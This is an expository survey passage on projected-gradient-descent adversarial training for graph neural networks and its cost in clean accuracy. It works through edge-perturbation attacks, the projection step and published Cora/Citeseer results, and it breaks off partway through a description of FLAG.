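# Projected gradient descent adversarial training for graph neural networks and its cost in clean accuracy

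## Adversarial training on images and what changes on a graph

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier resistant to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. At each training step, an attack looks for a small alteration that raises the current model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input with its original label. Researchers developed the method mainly on images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct prediction into a confident mistake. It is the standard defence for image classifiers, but a model trained this way usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

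Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify data made up of nodes and the links between them, such as papers and their citations or users and their friendships. A GNN repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so the links are part of the input and an attacker can tamper with them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on GNNs. In one of its examples, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change how a model classifies an account he does not control.

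A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified limit on the alterations. On images, adversarial training raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Researchers have tried to apply the method to graphs since 2019, and they disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy there is real, small or avoidable.

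### The method on images

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss (a measure of error) small over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

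Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label and L is the loss. For each image, the attacker picks an alteration δᵢ from a permitted set 𝒮 to maximize the loss. Training then picks the model parameters θ to minimize that worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual rule lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as 8/255.

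Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network. For an image x with label y, projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, so every value moves by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, its permitted range is 92 to 108, and the attack starts it at a random 105. If the loss rises with the value and α is 2, the first step moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The method is called descent because it descends on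 the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps on each CIFAR-10 training image and then updated the model on the result.

Their case for PGD rested on an experiment in which they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that any attack relying on gradients alone would do little better than PGD, and that a model able to withstand PGD would withstand those attacks too. An attack that takes a single large step needs less computation, but networks trained against it overfitted to its particular alterations and remained vulnerable to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image, although ordinary training made them reasonably accurate.

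### What robustness costs on images

On CIFAR-10, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 percentage points. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and robust accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

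Those figures are from 2017. The public leaderboard RobustBench now compares models under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. Its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026, show how poorly an undefended model performs and how much the defence has improved.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
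| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading model (2024), WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. MeanSparse, a close rival, scores 75.28% under the standard battery of attacks but 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which is built against the particular defended model. Small leads in robust accuracy can vanish under adaptive attacks, and the same caution applies to every defence for graphs.

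The table understates the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The leading model's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the undefended model's 94.78%, but the leading model is far larger, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) aims to measure the loss in clean accuracy more fairly by comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact architecture match at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the mean loss was 7.9 points, ranging from 2.2 to 15.8. The mean was 14.0 points for ten CIFAR-100 models at the same limit and 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet models at the smaller limit of 4/255. Bunzel took the baselines from published papers and model libraries without retraining any models, so differences in training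 recipe make the figures somewhat less precise. Still, the loss of about eight points on CIFAR-10 is the best available reference point for results on graphs. The newest models do better than that average, with the ten most robust trailing the best ordinary classifier of any architecture by a mean of 5.9 points.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) argues that for some data no training method can make a model robust without lowering its clean accuracy. Its example has two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and a small alteration cannot change its sign. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 on the label's side. Each weak feature indicates the right label only about 51% of the time, but their average is right more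 than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves all those means to the wrong side, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A model that must withstand this attack has to ignore the weak features and accept the strong feature's 95% accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The bound comes from the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong. To classify those correctly, a model has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, and the attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95%.

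Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. It argues that near-identical images from different classes are so rare that they do not appear in the standard test sets, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust there. If so, the trade-off comes from current training methods. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the example does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. This objection has some merit, because once the attacker has shifted all the weak features toward the other class, that class's label is more likely for the altered input, and it is odd to count a classifier as fooled for choosing it. The trade-off nonetheless persists in practice.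 *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists many remedies, including extra unlabelled data, but still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

Tsipras and colleagues also found an exception: adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on only a few examples, most clearly on MNIST. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. They attribute the benefit to the altered inputs acting as extra training data, which helps most when real data are scarce. This exception is relevant to graph benchmarks because they have very few labels.

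### Node classification and one graph convolution

In node classification, the input is a single graph, and the task is to label its nodes given the labels of a few. A common test bed is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes and has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested it on 1,000 others.

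The links enter the model as an adjacency matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 if they do not. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, still the usual baseline, updates all nodes at once with the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

H holds the current features, one row per node. Ã is A with ones on its diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour, and D̃ holds the resulting neighbour counts. W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Ignoring W and σ, the new value at node i is the sum of the values at i and its neighbours, with the value at each node j multiplied by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the neighbour counts of i and j.

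Three nodes are enough to show the weakness. Each node has one feature, the weight is 1, and σ is left out. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Nodes 1 and 2 have the feature 1 and share an edge. Node 3 has the feature −3 and no edges. An attacker adds one edge between nodes 1 and 3.

| Node | Feature | Score before | Score after the added edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.00 | 1/3 + 1/√6 − 3/√6 = −0.48 |
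| 2 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 + 1/√6 = 0.91 |
| 3 | −3 | −3.00 | −3/2 + 1/√6 = −1.09 |

Node 1 moves from class A to class B, although its own feature has not changed. Node 2's score also changes, even though the new edge does not touch it, because node 1 now has more neighbours and each gets less weight. A second convolution carries the effect further. It would leave node 2's score at 1.00 on the original graph but gives 0.26 on the altered one.

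Trained models on real graphs have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) attacked GCNs on Cora one node at a time. For each run they chose 50 correctly classified target nodes, including both well-connected and poorly connected nodes and both high- and low-confidence predictions. With one change allowed per target, PGD flipped 29.3% of the predictions. PR-BCD, a later attack that scales to larger graphs by searching a random block of possible edges at a time, flipped 32.1%. Even a crude method that uses no gradients and picks edges by the nodes' degree and features flipped 13.2%. Nodes with many neighbours are harder to flip, as the arithmetic above suggests. Ngo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing too few of them.

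### Kinds of attack and the two learning settings

A structural attack adds or deletes edges, while a feature attack changes the data attached to the nodes. Ngo and colleagues ran targeted attacks, each aimed at one node. The attacks that matter most for adversarial training are broader and use one set of edge changes to cause as many errors as possible across all the test nodes. A budget limits the total number of changes, usually to a percentage of the edges in the graph. Some experiments add a local constraint, which limits the changes at each node so that the attacker cannot use the whole budget to rewire a few neighbourhoods.

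Attacks also differ in their timing. In a test-time attack (evasion), the attacker waits until the model has trained on the original graph, then alters the graph on which it makes predictions. In a training-time attack (poisoning), the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. The same alterations can work for both. When Ngo and colleagues retrained their GCNs on the graphs that PGD had altered, the share of flipped targets rose from 29.3% to 31.7%. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) defines adversarial training on graphs as a defence against test-time attacks.

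The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full access to the model can follow its gradients directly, while one with only the training data and labels has to build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the alterations work on the real one. Ngo and colleagues mostly tested this weaker attacker, and results against it may make a defence look stronger than an adaptive attack would.

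The other distinction, between transductive and inductive training, has no real counterpart in image classification. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes and their edges, and only their labels are missing. In Kipf and Welling's Cora experiment, for example, the model trains on 140 labels but uses the words and citations of all 2,708 papers. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph only at evaluation, as when new users join a social network after its spam filter has been trained.

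Test-time attacks are a poor fit for the transductive setting. Zügner and colleagues thought it unrealistic to hold the model fixed there, since it is trained on the same graph it has to label. An attacker who alters that graph would normally do so before training. Gosch and colleagues add that if the graph changes after training, the problem is strictly speaking inductive, with the attacker's edits as the only new data. The training graph already contained every test node in its unaltered form, which can make a defence look better than it is. Nearly all the early experiments with adversarial training on graphs used this setting.

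### What does not carry over from images

Gosch and colleagues write the training objective for a graph G with m labelled nodes as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big)$$

where ℬ(G) is the set of altered graphs within the budget, f the GNN and ℓ the loss at one node. It looks like the image objective, but the maximum has moved. For images it stands inside the average, so every picture gets its own alteration and the attack on one picture has no bearing on the next. Here it stands outside the sum. The attacker has to find one altered graph that is bad for all the labelled nodes together, and an edge that hurts one node may help another.

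PGD itself does not fit graphs either, because it relies on small steps. It can change a colour value from 100 to 102, but an entry of the adjacency matrix must be 0 or 1, depending on whether the edge is present. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues judged gradient methods unsuited to graphs and designed a different kind of attack. The first transfer of PGD to graphs, in 2019, got around this by letting edges take fractional values during the search.

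Clipping also works differently on a graph. On an image, each value has its own limit of 8/255, so the attack can clip each one independently. On a graph, all possible edges share one budget. Cora has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows about 271 changes among them. The projection therefore has to divide the budget among the pairs, leaving some with none.

Changes to a graph also spread. After k rounds of combining neighbours, a node in these models has taken in information from every node up to k steps away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). A single edge can therefore affect predictions at nodes that are not directly connected to either of its ends. Before running their experiments, Zügner and colleagues thought this might make predictions steadier, because each draws on many nodes at once, or might let one false link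 set off a cascade. Their attacks succeeded with few changes, which supports the second possibility, at least for models without adversarial training.

Node classification also offers much less training data than image classification. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 separate training images, and adversarial training computes a new attack on each one every epoch. A node classifier often has only one graph, so every training step attacks the same graph, with the same 140 labels in the case of Cora. The small-sample result of Tsipras and colleagues gives some reason to hope that adversarial training might improve clean accuracy when data are this scarce, but it is equally possible that the model memorises the one graph it has.

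The last obstacle, knowing whether an altered input still fits its label, is the hardest to engineer away. The limit of 8/255 makes sense for images because a picture altered that little normally still shows the same thing, and people can check doubtful cases by eye. In tests by Bartoldson and colleagues, AutoAttack made their leading model misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team, together with the language model GPT-4, then tried to classify the altered versions. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels, because some had become unreadable and others clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. So even with its tight limit, the image benchmark counts some predictions as errors when, by this judgment, the label no longer fits the image.

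Nobody can check an altered citation network by eye. Zügner and colleagues instead required that the altered graph keep roughly the same degree distribution (how many nodes have each number of links). This test catches crude tampering, but it can't determine whether a paper with three new citations still belongs to its old class. Later work could settle that question only on synthetic graphs. If the paper no longer belongs to that class, adversarial training teaches the model a wrong label, which may cause some of the loss in clean accuracy.

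## The first transfer: PGD on edges, 2019

In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) found a way to run PGD on edges and used the attack to train a GCN. They call this the first optimization-based adversarial training for GNNs. They write in the abstract that it raises robustness "without sacrificing classification accuracy on original graph".

The experiments use the transductive setting and two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. For Cora, they use the same numbers of labelled and test papers as Kipf and Welling. Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links and six classes, with 120 labelled papers for training and 1,000 for testing. Each result is an average over five random training and test splits.

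### An attack as a list of numbers

A graph with N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and an attacker can make one change at each pair: delete the edge if it exists, or add it if it does not. Xu and colleagues give every pair a variable that is 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 otherwise. Written in a row, these variables form the edge-change vector s. Laid out as a symmetric table, like the adjacency matrix, they form the matrix S. The altered graph is then

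$$A' = A + C\circ S, \qquad C=\bar{A}-A$$

Ā is the adjacency matrix of the complement graph, which has an edge wherever A has none. An entry of C is therefore +1 where the attacker could add an edge and −1 where the attacker could delete one. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of S determines whether the corresponding change in C is made.

In the three-node graph from the previous section, nodes 1 and 2 share an edge and node 3 has none. The entries of C for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are −1, +1 and +1, in that order. The attack that moved node 1 to the wrong class added the edge 1–3, so its edge-change vector is (0, 1, 0).

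On Cora, s has 3,665,278 entries, and a 5% budget allows 271 changes. The number of ways to choose those changes has more than 1,200 digits, so the attack cannot try them all and needs some guide to which changes matter.

### Fractional edges and the gradient step

Gradients can guide the search once the variables are continuous. Xu and colleagues let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1 during it, which turns edges into weighted links. The GCN formula also works with weighted links.

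In the three-node graph, suppose the attacker adds the edge 1–3 with weight w. Node 1's score falls smoothly as w grows, from 1.00 at w = 0 to 0.47 at 0.25, 0.07 at 0.5, −0.24 at 0.75 and −0.48 at 1. From the slope at w = 0, which is about −2.5, the attacker can correctly infer that this edge is worth adding. But a straight line with that slope would give a score of −1.50 for the full edge, much lower than the actual −0.48. This is one reason to take many steps and recompute the gradient after each.

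The attacker minimizes a loss f, the sum of a term for each node. Xu and colleagues tried two versions. The first is the negative of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and it falls as the model gives less probability to a node's label. The second adapts an image attack by Carlini and Wagner and looks at the margin between classes:

$$f_i=\max\Big\{Z_{i,y_i}-\max_{c\neq y_i}Z_{i,c},\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

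Z_{i,c} is the probability the model assigns to class c at node i, and yᵢ is the node's label. The loss falls until some wrong class's probability exceeds the labelled class's by κ, after which the attacker gains nothing more from that node. The two resulting attacks are called CE-PGD and CW-PGD.

The attacker does not see the true labels of the test nodes, so Xu and colleagues substitute the predictions of a separately trained model, following earlier work on training-time attacks. This makes the attack more realistic and probably a little weaker. About 18% of those predictions are wrong on Cora, and pushing a node away from a wrong label cannot turn a correct prediction into an error and may correct an existing error.

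Each iteration takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto the permitted set:

$$s^{(t)}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f(s^{(t-1)})\right),\qquad \mathcal{S}=\Big\{s:\;0\le s_i\le 1,\;\textstyle\sum_i s_i\le\Delta\Big\}$$

Δ is the budget, measured in number of edges. The step size ηₜ is 200/√t, and the paper's convergence plots run for 200 iterations. The update resembles the one for images, except that it uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. All edges share one budget, so the relative sizes of their gradients affect which edges the attack changes.

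### The projection, worked by hand

After a gradient step, some entries may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The projection finds the closest permitted vector, measured by squared distance. If clipping every entry to the range already brings the sum within Δ, the work is done. Otherwise the projection subtracts the same number μ from every entry before clipping, and chooses μ so that the sum equals Δ exactly:

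$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(a)_i=\min\{1,\max\{0,\;a_i-\mu\}\},\qquad \sum_i \min\{1,\max\{0,\;a_i-\mu\}\}=\Delta$$

Xu and colleagues derive this with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which acts as a penalty on each unit of budget used. They can then choose each sᵢ separately to minimize ½(sᵢ − aᵢ)² + μsᵢ. The derivative is zero at sᵢ = aᵢ − μ, and this value is clipped if it falls outside the allowed range. The penalty is the same for every pair because every edge change uses the same amount of budget.

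Suppose there are four possible changes, the budget is 1, and the gradient step has produced (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1). Each value is within range, but they add up to 2.1. If only the first three entries remain positive after subtracting μ, then 2.0 − 3μ = 1 and μ = 1/3. The result is about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0), which adds up to 1 before rounding. The assumption holds, since 0.1 − 1/3 is negative.

With millions of entries, it isn't known in advance which ones will stay above zero. Xu and colleagues therefore search for μ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. The interval runs from the smallest entry minus 1, where every clipped entry would be 1, to the largest entry, where every clipped entry would be 0. The sum of the clipped entries never increases as μ rises, so the sum at each trial value shows which half to keep.

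| Trial | Interval for μ | Midpoint | Sum after subtracting and clipping | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 0 | 2.10 | Raise μ |
| 2 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Lower μ |
| 3 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.225 | 1.33 | Raise μ |
| 4 | 0.225 to 0.45 | 0.3375 | 0.99 | Lower μ |

Four trials bring the midpoint to within 0.005 of the exact answer, and eleven halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.001. The number of halvings grows only logarithmically with the desired precision, but each trial sums the entire vector.

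Dividing each entry by 2.1 would also meet the budget, giving about (0.43, 0.33, 0.19, 0.05), but that vector is further from the starting point and leaves all four entries above zero. Subtraction sets the smallest entry to zero and leaves more of the budget for the largest, which suits an attack that must eventually choose a small number of whole edges.

### From fractions back to edges

An attack must add or remove whole edges, so the last stage treats each entry of s as the probability of changing whether the corresponding pair of nodes is connected. Xu and colleagues make 20 random draws, deciding each change independently. They discard draws that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

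The projection limits only the expected number of changes, so some draws exceed the budget. With the probabilities from the worked example, where the budget is 1, a draw contains no changes 26% of the time, one change 50% of the time and two or more 24% of the time. On Cora, close to half of the draws could exceed the budget if the attack spreads its probability over many pairs, but the chance that all 20 do so would still be negligible.

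Sampling can also weaken the attack found during the search. In the three-node graph, an edge of weight 0.6 is enough to give node 1 a negative score and the wrong class. Sampling at that weight leaves the edge out 40% of the time, and node 1 then keeps its original score of 1.00. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, list this relaxation gap as one of the main drawbacks of PGD on edges, along with poor scaling. Their version changes the starting point of the search and draws 100 samples that all stay within the budget.

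### How strong the attack was

Xu and colleagues first tested the attack on ordinarily trained GCNs with a budget of 5% of the edges. They compared it with three existing methods. DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without using gradients. Meta-Self is a training-time attack that optimizes the graph through the training process. The greedy attack is a variant of Meta-Self that leaves the model's weights fixed, which makes it the fairest comparison for PGD.

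| Attack on an ordinary GCN, 5% budget | Accuracy on Cora | Accuracy on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DICE | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Meta-Self | 77.3% | 68.8% |
| Greedy | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| CE-PGD | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| CW-PGD | 72.2% | 62.9% |

On Cora, CE-PGD lowered the model's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 7.0 for the greedy attack. Gradients through fractional edges were therefore more useful than earlier researchers had expected. PGD can also revise an early choice, whereas a greedy search normally commits to each edge as it goes.

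*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) showed that cross-entropy is a poor attack loss when one budget covers many nodes. The loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction gets worse, so the attacker can use edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified. In the paper's experiments on large graphs, cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. The margin loss stops at −κ, but it gives no preference to nodes close to the decision boundary, so it can waste edge changes on confident predictions that never flip. Geisler and colleagues found that better losses could double the strength of an attack. The robust accuracies from 2019 are therefore upper estimates for both the ordinary and the defended model.

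The budget also had no local constraint, so the attacker could place dozens of the 271 changes at a single paper, even though an average paper in Cora has about four neighbours.

Xu and colleagues designed a second attack for a model that can be retrained in response. Like adversarial training, it alternates between changing the graph and updating the weights, but the attacker commits to a change before the model is retrained. In adversarial training, the attacker moves second, responding to the trained model. Xu and colleagues prove that the attacker does at least as well in this order, so adversarial training addresses the harder case for the defender.

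Their experiment on the retrainable model shows that the computation can fall short of the theory. The cross-entropy version of this second attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora to 73.6%. Retraining during the attack should have helped the model, but its accuracy ended lower, at 69.2%. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights may be poorly optimized, so some of the errors may come from the weights rather than the altered edges.

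### The training loop

For adversarial training, Xu and colleagues return to cross-entropy and place the PGD attack inside the training of the GCN. Each of the 1,000 iterations has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, take 20 PGD steps on s to raise the model's training loss.
2. With s fixed, take one gradient step on the weights, at a learning rate of 0.01, to lower the loss on the altered graph.

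Ordinary training needed 200 iterations. The robust version makes five times as many weight updates and adds 20,000 attack steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. It therefore needs about 100 times as many passes as ordinary training, and the larger matrices used in the attack add further computation.

The published algorithm differs from the image version in two ways. Image training usually starts each attack from a new random point, but this loop continues from the edge changes of the previous iteration. It also omits the random draws that turn fractional edges into whole ones, so the weights are updated on a graph with fractional edges, although the attack at test time uses whole ones. Both choices save computation and narrow the range of altered graphs that the model is trained on. Xu and colleagues did not test how much either choice matters.

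Xu and colleagues doubled the number of hidden units, the values that the first layer computes for each node, from 16 to 32, citing Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust image classifiers needed more capacity. The extra width could account for some of the change in accuracy if the ordinary model had kept 16 units. However, *train.py*, the released script for the ordinary model, also sets 32 by default, so both models may have had the same width.

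The instructions that Xu and colleagues released with their code require the user to train an ordinary model first to obtain predicted labels. The script saves these predictions for every node outside the training set. On Cora, it saves predictions for 2,568 nodes, including all 1,000 test nodes, alongside the 140 true labels. Training a second model on such pseudo-labels is called self-training, and Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the 2019 gain in robust accuracy to it.

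### Why the method does not scale

An ordinary GCN processes only the edges that exist. The attack also needs a gradient for every unconnected pair of nodes, because any missing edge might be worth adding. Cora has 675 times as many node pairs as edges. Each attack step updates every pair, each trial value of μ requires another sum over all pairs, and each random draw requires a decision for every pair.

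The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed, another common citation network, has 19,717 nodes, about seven times as many as Cora, and 194 million pairs, 53 times as many. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack of this kind on PubMed needs around 20 GB of memory. A social network with a million users would have 500 billion pairs, and storing one four-byte number for each would take two terabytes.

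Within a year, some of the same researchers called the 2019 method infeasible for large graphs. Their paper, *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gives no PGD result for PubMed and reports that a single PGD attack on Cora took about 150 seconds. They proposed a greedy replacement that never uses fractional edges. It calculates the gradient on the current graph, flips a batch of the most promising node pairs, and repeats until the budget runs out. This took 36 seconds on Citeseer. The replacement also ran on PubMed, where it lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 80.7%. It needs fewer gradient calculations than PGD, but each one still covers every pair of nodes. The later PR-BCD attack avoids this by calculating gradients only for random blocks of pairs.

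The follow-up also repeated adversarial training on Cora, once with each attack inside the loop.

| GCN on Cora | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under greedy attack | Accuracy under CE-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| Trained with greedy attack | 81.9% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Trained with CE-PGD | 82.0% | 79.2% | 78.0% |

Each robust model did slightly better against the attack it had trained on, but most of the protection carried over to the other attack. The 2020 paper describes its budget as a share of nodes, while the 2019 paper uses a share of edges, so the two columns may not represent equally large attacks. Both attacks also use the same kind of gradient, so this is a fairly weak test of whether the defence generalizes.

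### Results at a 5% budget

The main 2019 result used a 5% budget in both training and the attack. The attack followed the gradients of the model being tested, so the edge changes applied to the robust GCN were computed against that model rather than against the ordinary GCN.

| | Cora, ordinary | Cora, robust | Citeseer, ordinary | Citeseer, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.8% | 81.9% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
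| Robust accuracy (CE-PGD, 5%) | 72.0% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 67.8% |

Robust accuracy rose by 6.0 points on Cora and 3.8 on Citeseer. With the defence, the accuracy lost to the attack shrank by more than half, from 9.8 points to 3.9 on Cora and from 7.1 to 3.5 on Citeseer. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 and 0.2 points, which is best read as no change because the robust models' standard deviations across the five splits were 0.3 and 0.4 points.

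On this evidence graphs look very different from images, where Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two attacks are not equally severe. An undefended image classifier gets almost nothing right under a standard attack at 8/255, while the undefended GCN still classified 72% of Cora's test papers correctly. A defence with fewer errors to correct might also reduce clean accuracy less.

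### Clean accuracy as the training budget rises

Xu and colleagues then varied the budget on Cora from 5% to 20%, separately for training and for the attack. This is a harder test of the abstract's statement about clean accuracy than the 5% experiment. In the table below, each column is a model and each row is a CE-PGD attack strength.

| Budget in the attack | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 15% | Trained at 20% |
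|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean accuracy) | 81.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| 5% | 72.1% | **78.0%** | 76.1% | 75.2% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 67.9% | **73.6%** | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| 15% | 63.3% | 63.8% | 66.6% | **70.3%** | 67.1% |
| 20% | 59.8% | 59.9% | 63.7% | 63.7% | **66.5%** |

The top row falls at every step. Training at 5% lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, at 10% by 0.9, at 15% by 2.1 and at 20% by 3.2. The paper gives no standard deviations for these figures, but the decline is unlikely to be noise, because it is steady and reaches ten times the 0.3-point spread in the earlier experiment. The abstract's statement is therefore true only for the 5% model. The paper's conclusion repeats it without mentioning a budget.

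When the attack has the same budget as the training, the gain in robust accuracy over the ordinary model barely grows with that budget. It is 5.9 points at 5%, 6.3 at 10%, 7.0 at 15% and 6.7 at 20%. Raising the training budget from 5% to 20% multiplies the loss in clean accuracy many times over but adds less than a point to this gain. The larger budget is worthwhile only if larger attacks are expected.

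The best figure in each row, shown in bold, is always where the training and attack budgets match. This is partly expected, because a model trained against heavy tampering learns to rely less on edges and so loses accuracy when most of them are sound. The steep drop when the attack exceeds the training budget is more surprising. The model trained at 5% has 67.9% accuracy against a 10% attack, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary model, so nearly all of its advantage is gone. Doubling the attack from 271 changes to 542 lowers its accuracy by 10.1 points and the ordinary model's by only 4.8. Against a 20% attack, the two models differ by 0.1 points.

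A defence this sensitive to the size of the attack is of limited practical use, because the defender does not know the attacker's budget in advance. The training loop may be partly responsible. It attacks a single graph 1,000 times at one fixed budget, each time continuing from the last set of changes, so the model can adapt to changes of that size. Xu and colleagues call their robust model a universal defence, but they mean that it held up against CE-PGD, CW-PGD and the greedy attack. They also note that the gap between clean and robust accuracy widens as the budget increases, and conclude that robustness to larger attacks is harder to obtain.

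They recommend training at 10% to preserve accuracy on the original graph, and the table reasonably supports that choice. Averaged over the five rows, accuracy is 72.2% for the model trained at 10% and 72.3% for the one trained at 15%, compared with 70.3% at 5%, 71.0% at 20% and 68.9% with ordinary training. The 10% model is within 0.1 points of the best average and loses 1.2 points less accuracy on the original graph than the 15% model. However, it does not match the abstract's description, because it still loses 0.9 points on the original graph and, against a 5% attack, is 1.9 points less accurate than the model trained for that attack.

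## Training on perturbed features and injected nodes

Most of the difficulties of PGD on edges disappear if the attack changes node features instead. Each feature can change in small steps within its own limit, and the computation grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of node pairs. The adversarial training method used for images therefore applies almost unchanged, with the edges held fixed and adversarial noise added to the features during training. Researchers have since extended the idea to the features of fake nodes and to hidden layers. Several report higher clean accuracy than ordinary training gives. This seems to be evidence against a trade-off, but it applies to structural attacks only if the same models also withstand edge changes.

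### How FLAG works

The main example is FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs), which Kong, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (2020). They aimed to improve clean accuracy and report no results under attack. They treat adversarial noise as data augmentation, like flipping or cropping a photograph to get more training examples.

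Each update of the weights has four parts:

1. Give every feature a random starting noise between −α and α.
2. Run the model on the noisy features. One backward pass then yields two gradients, one for the weights and one for the noise.
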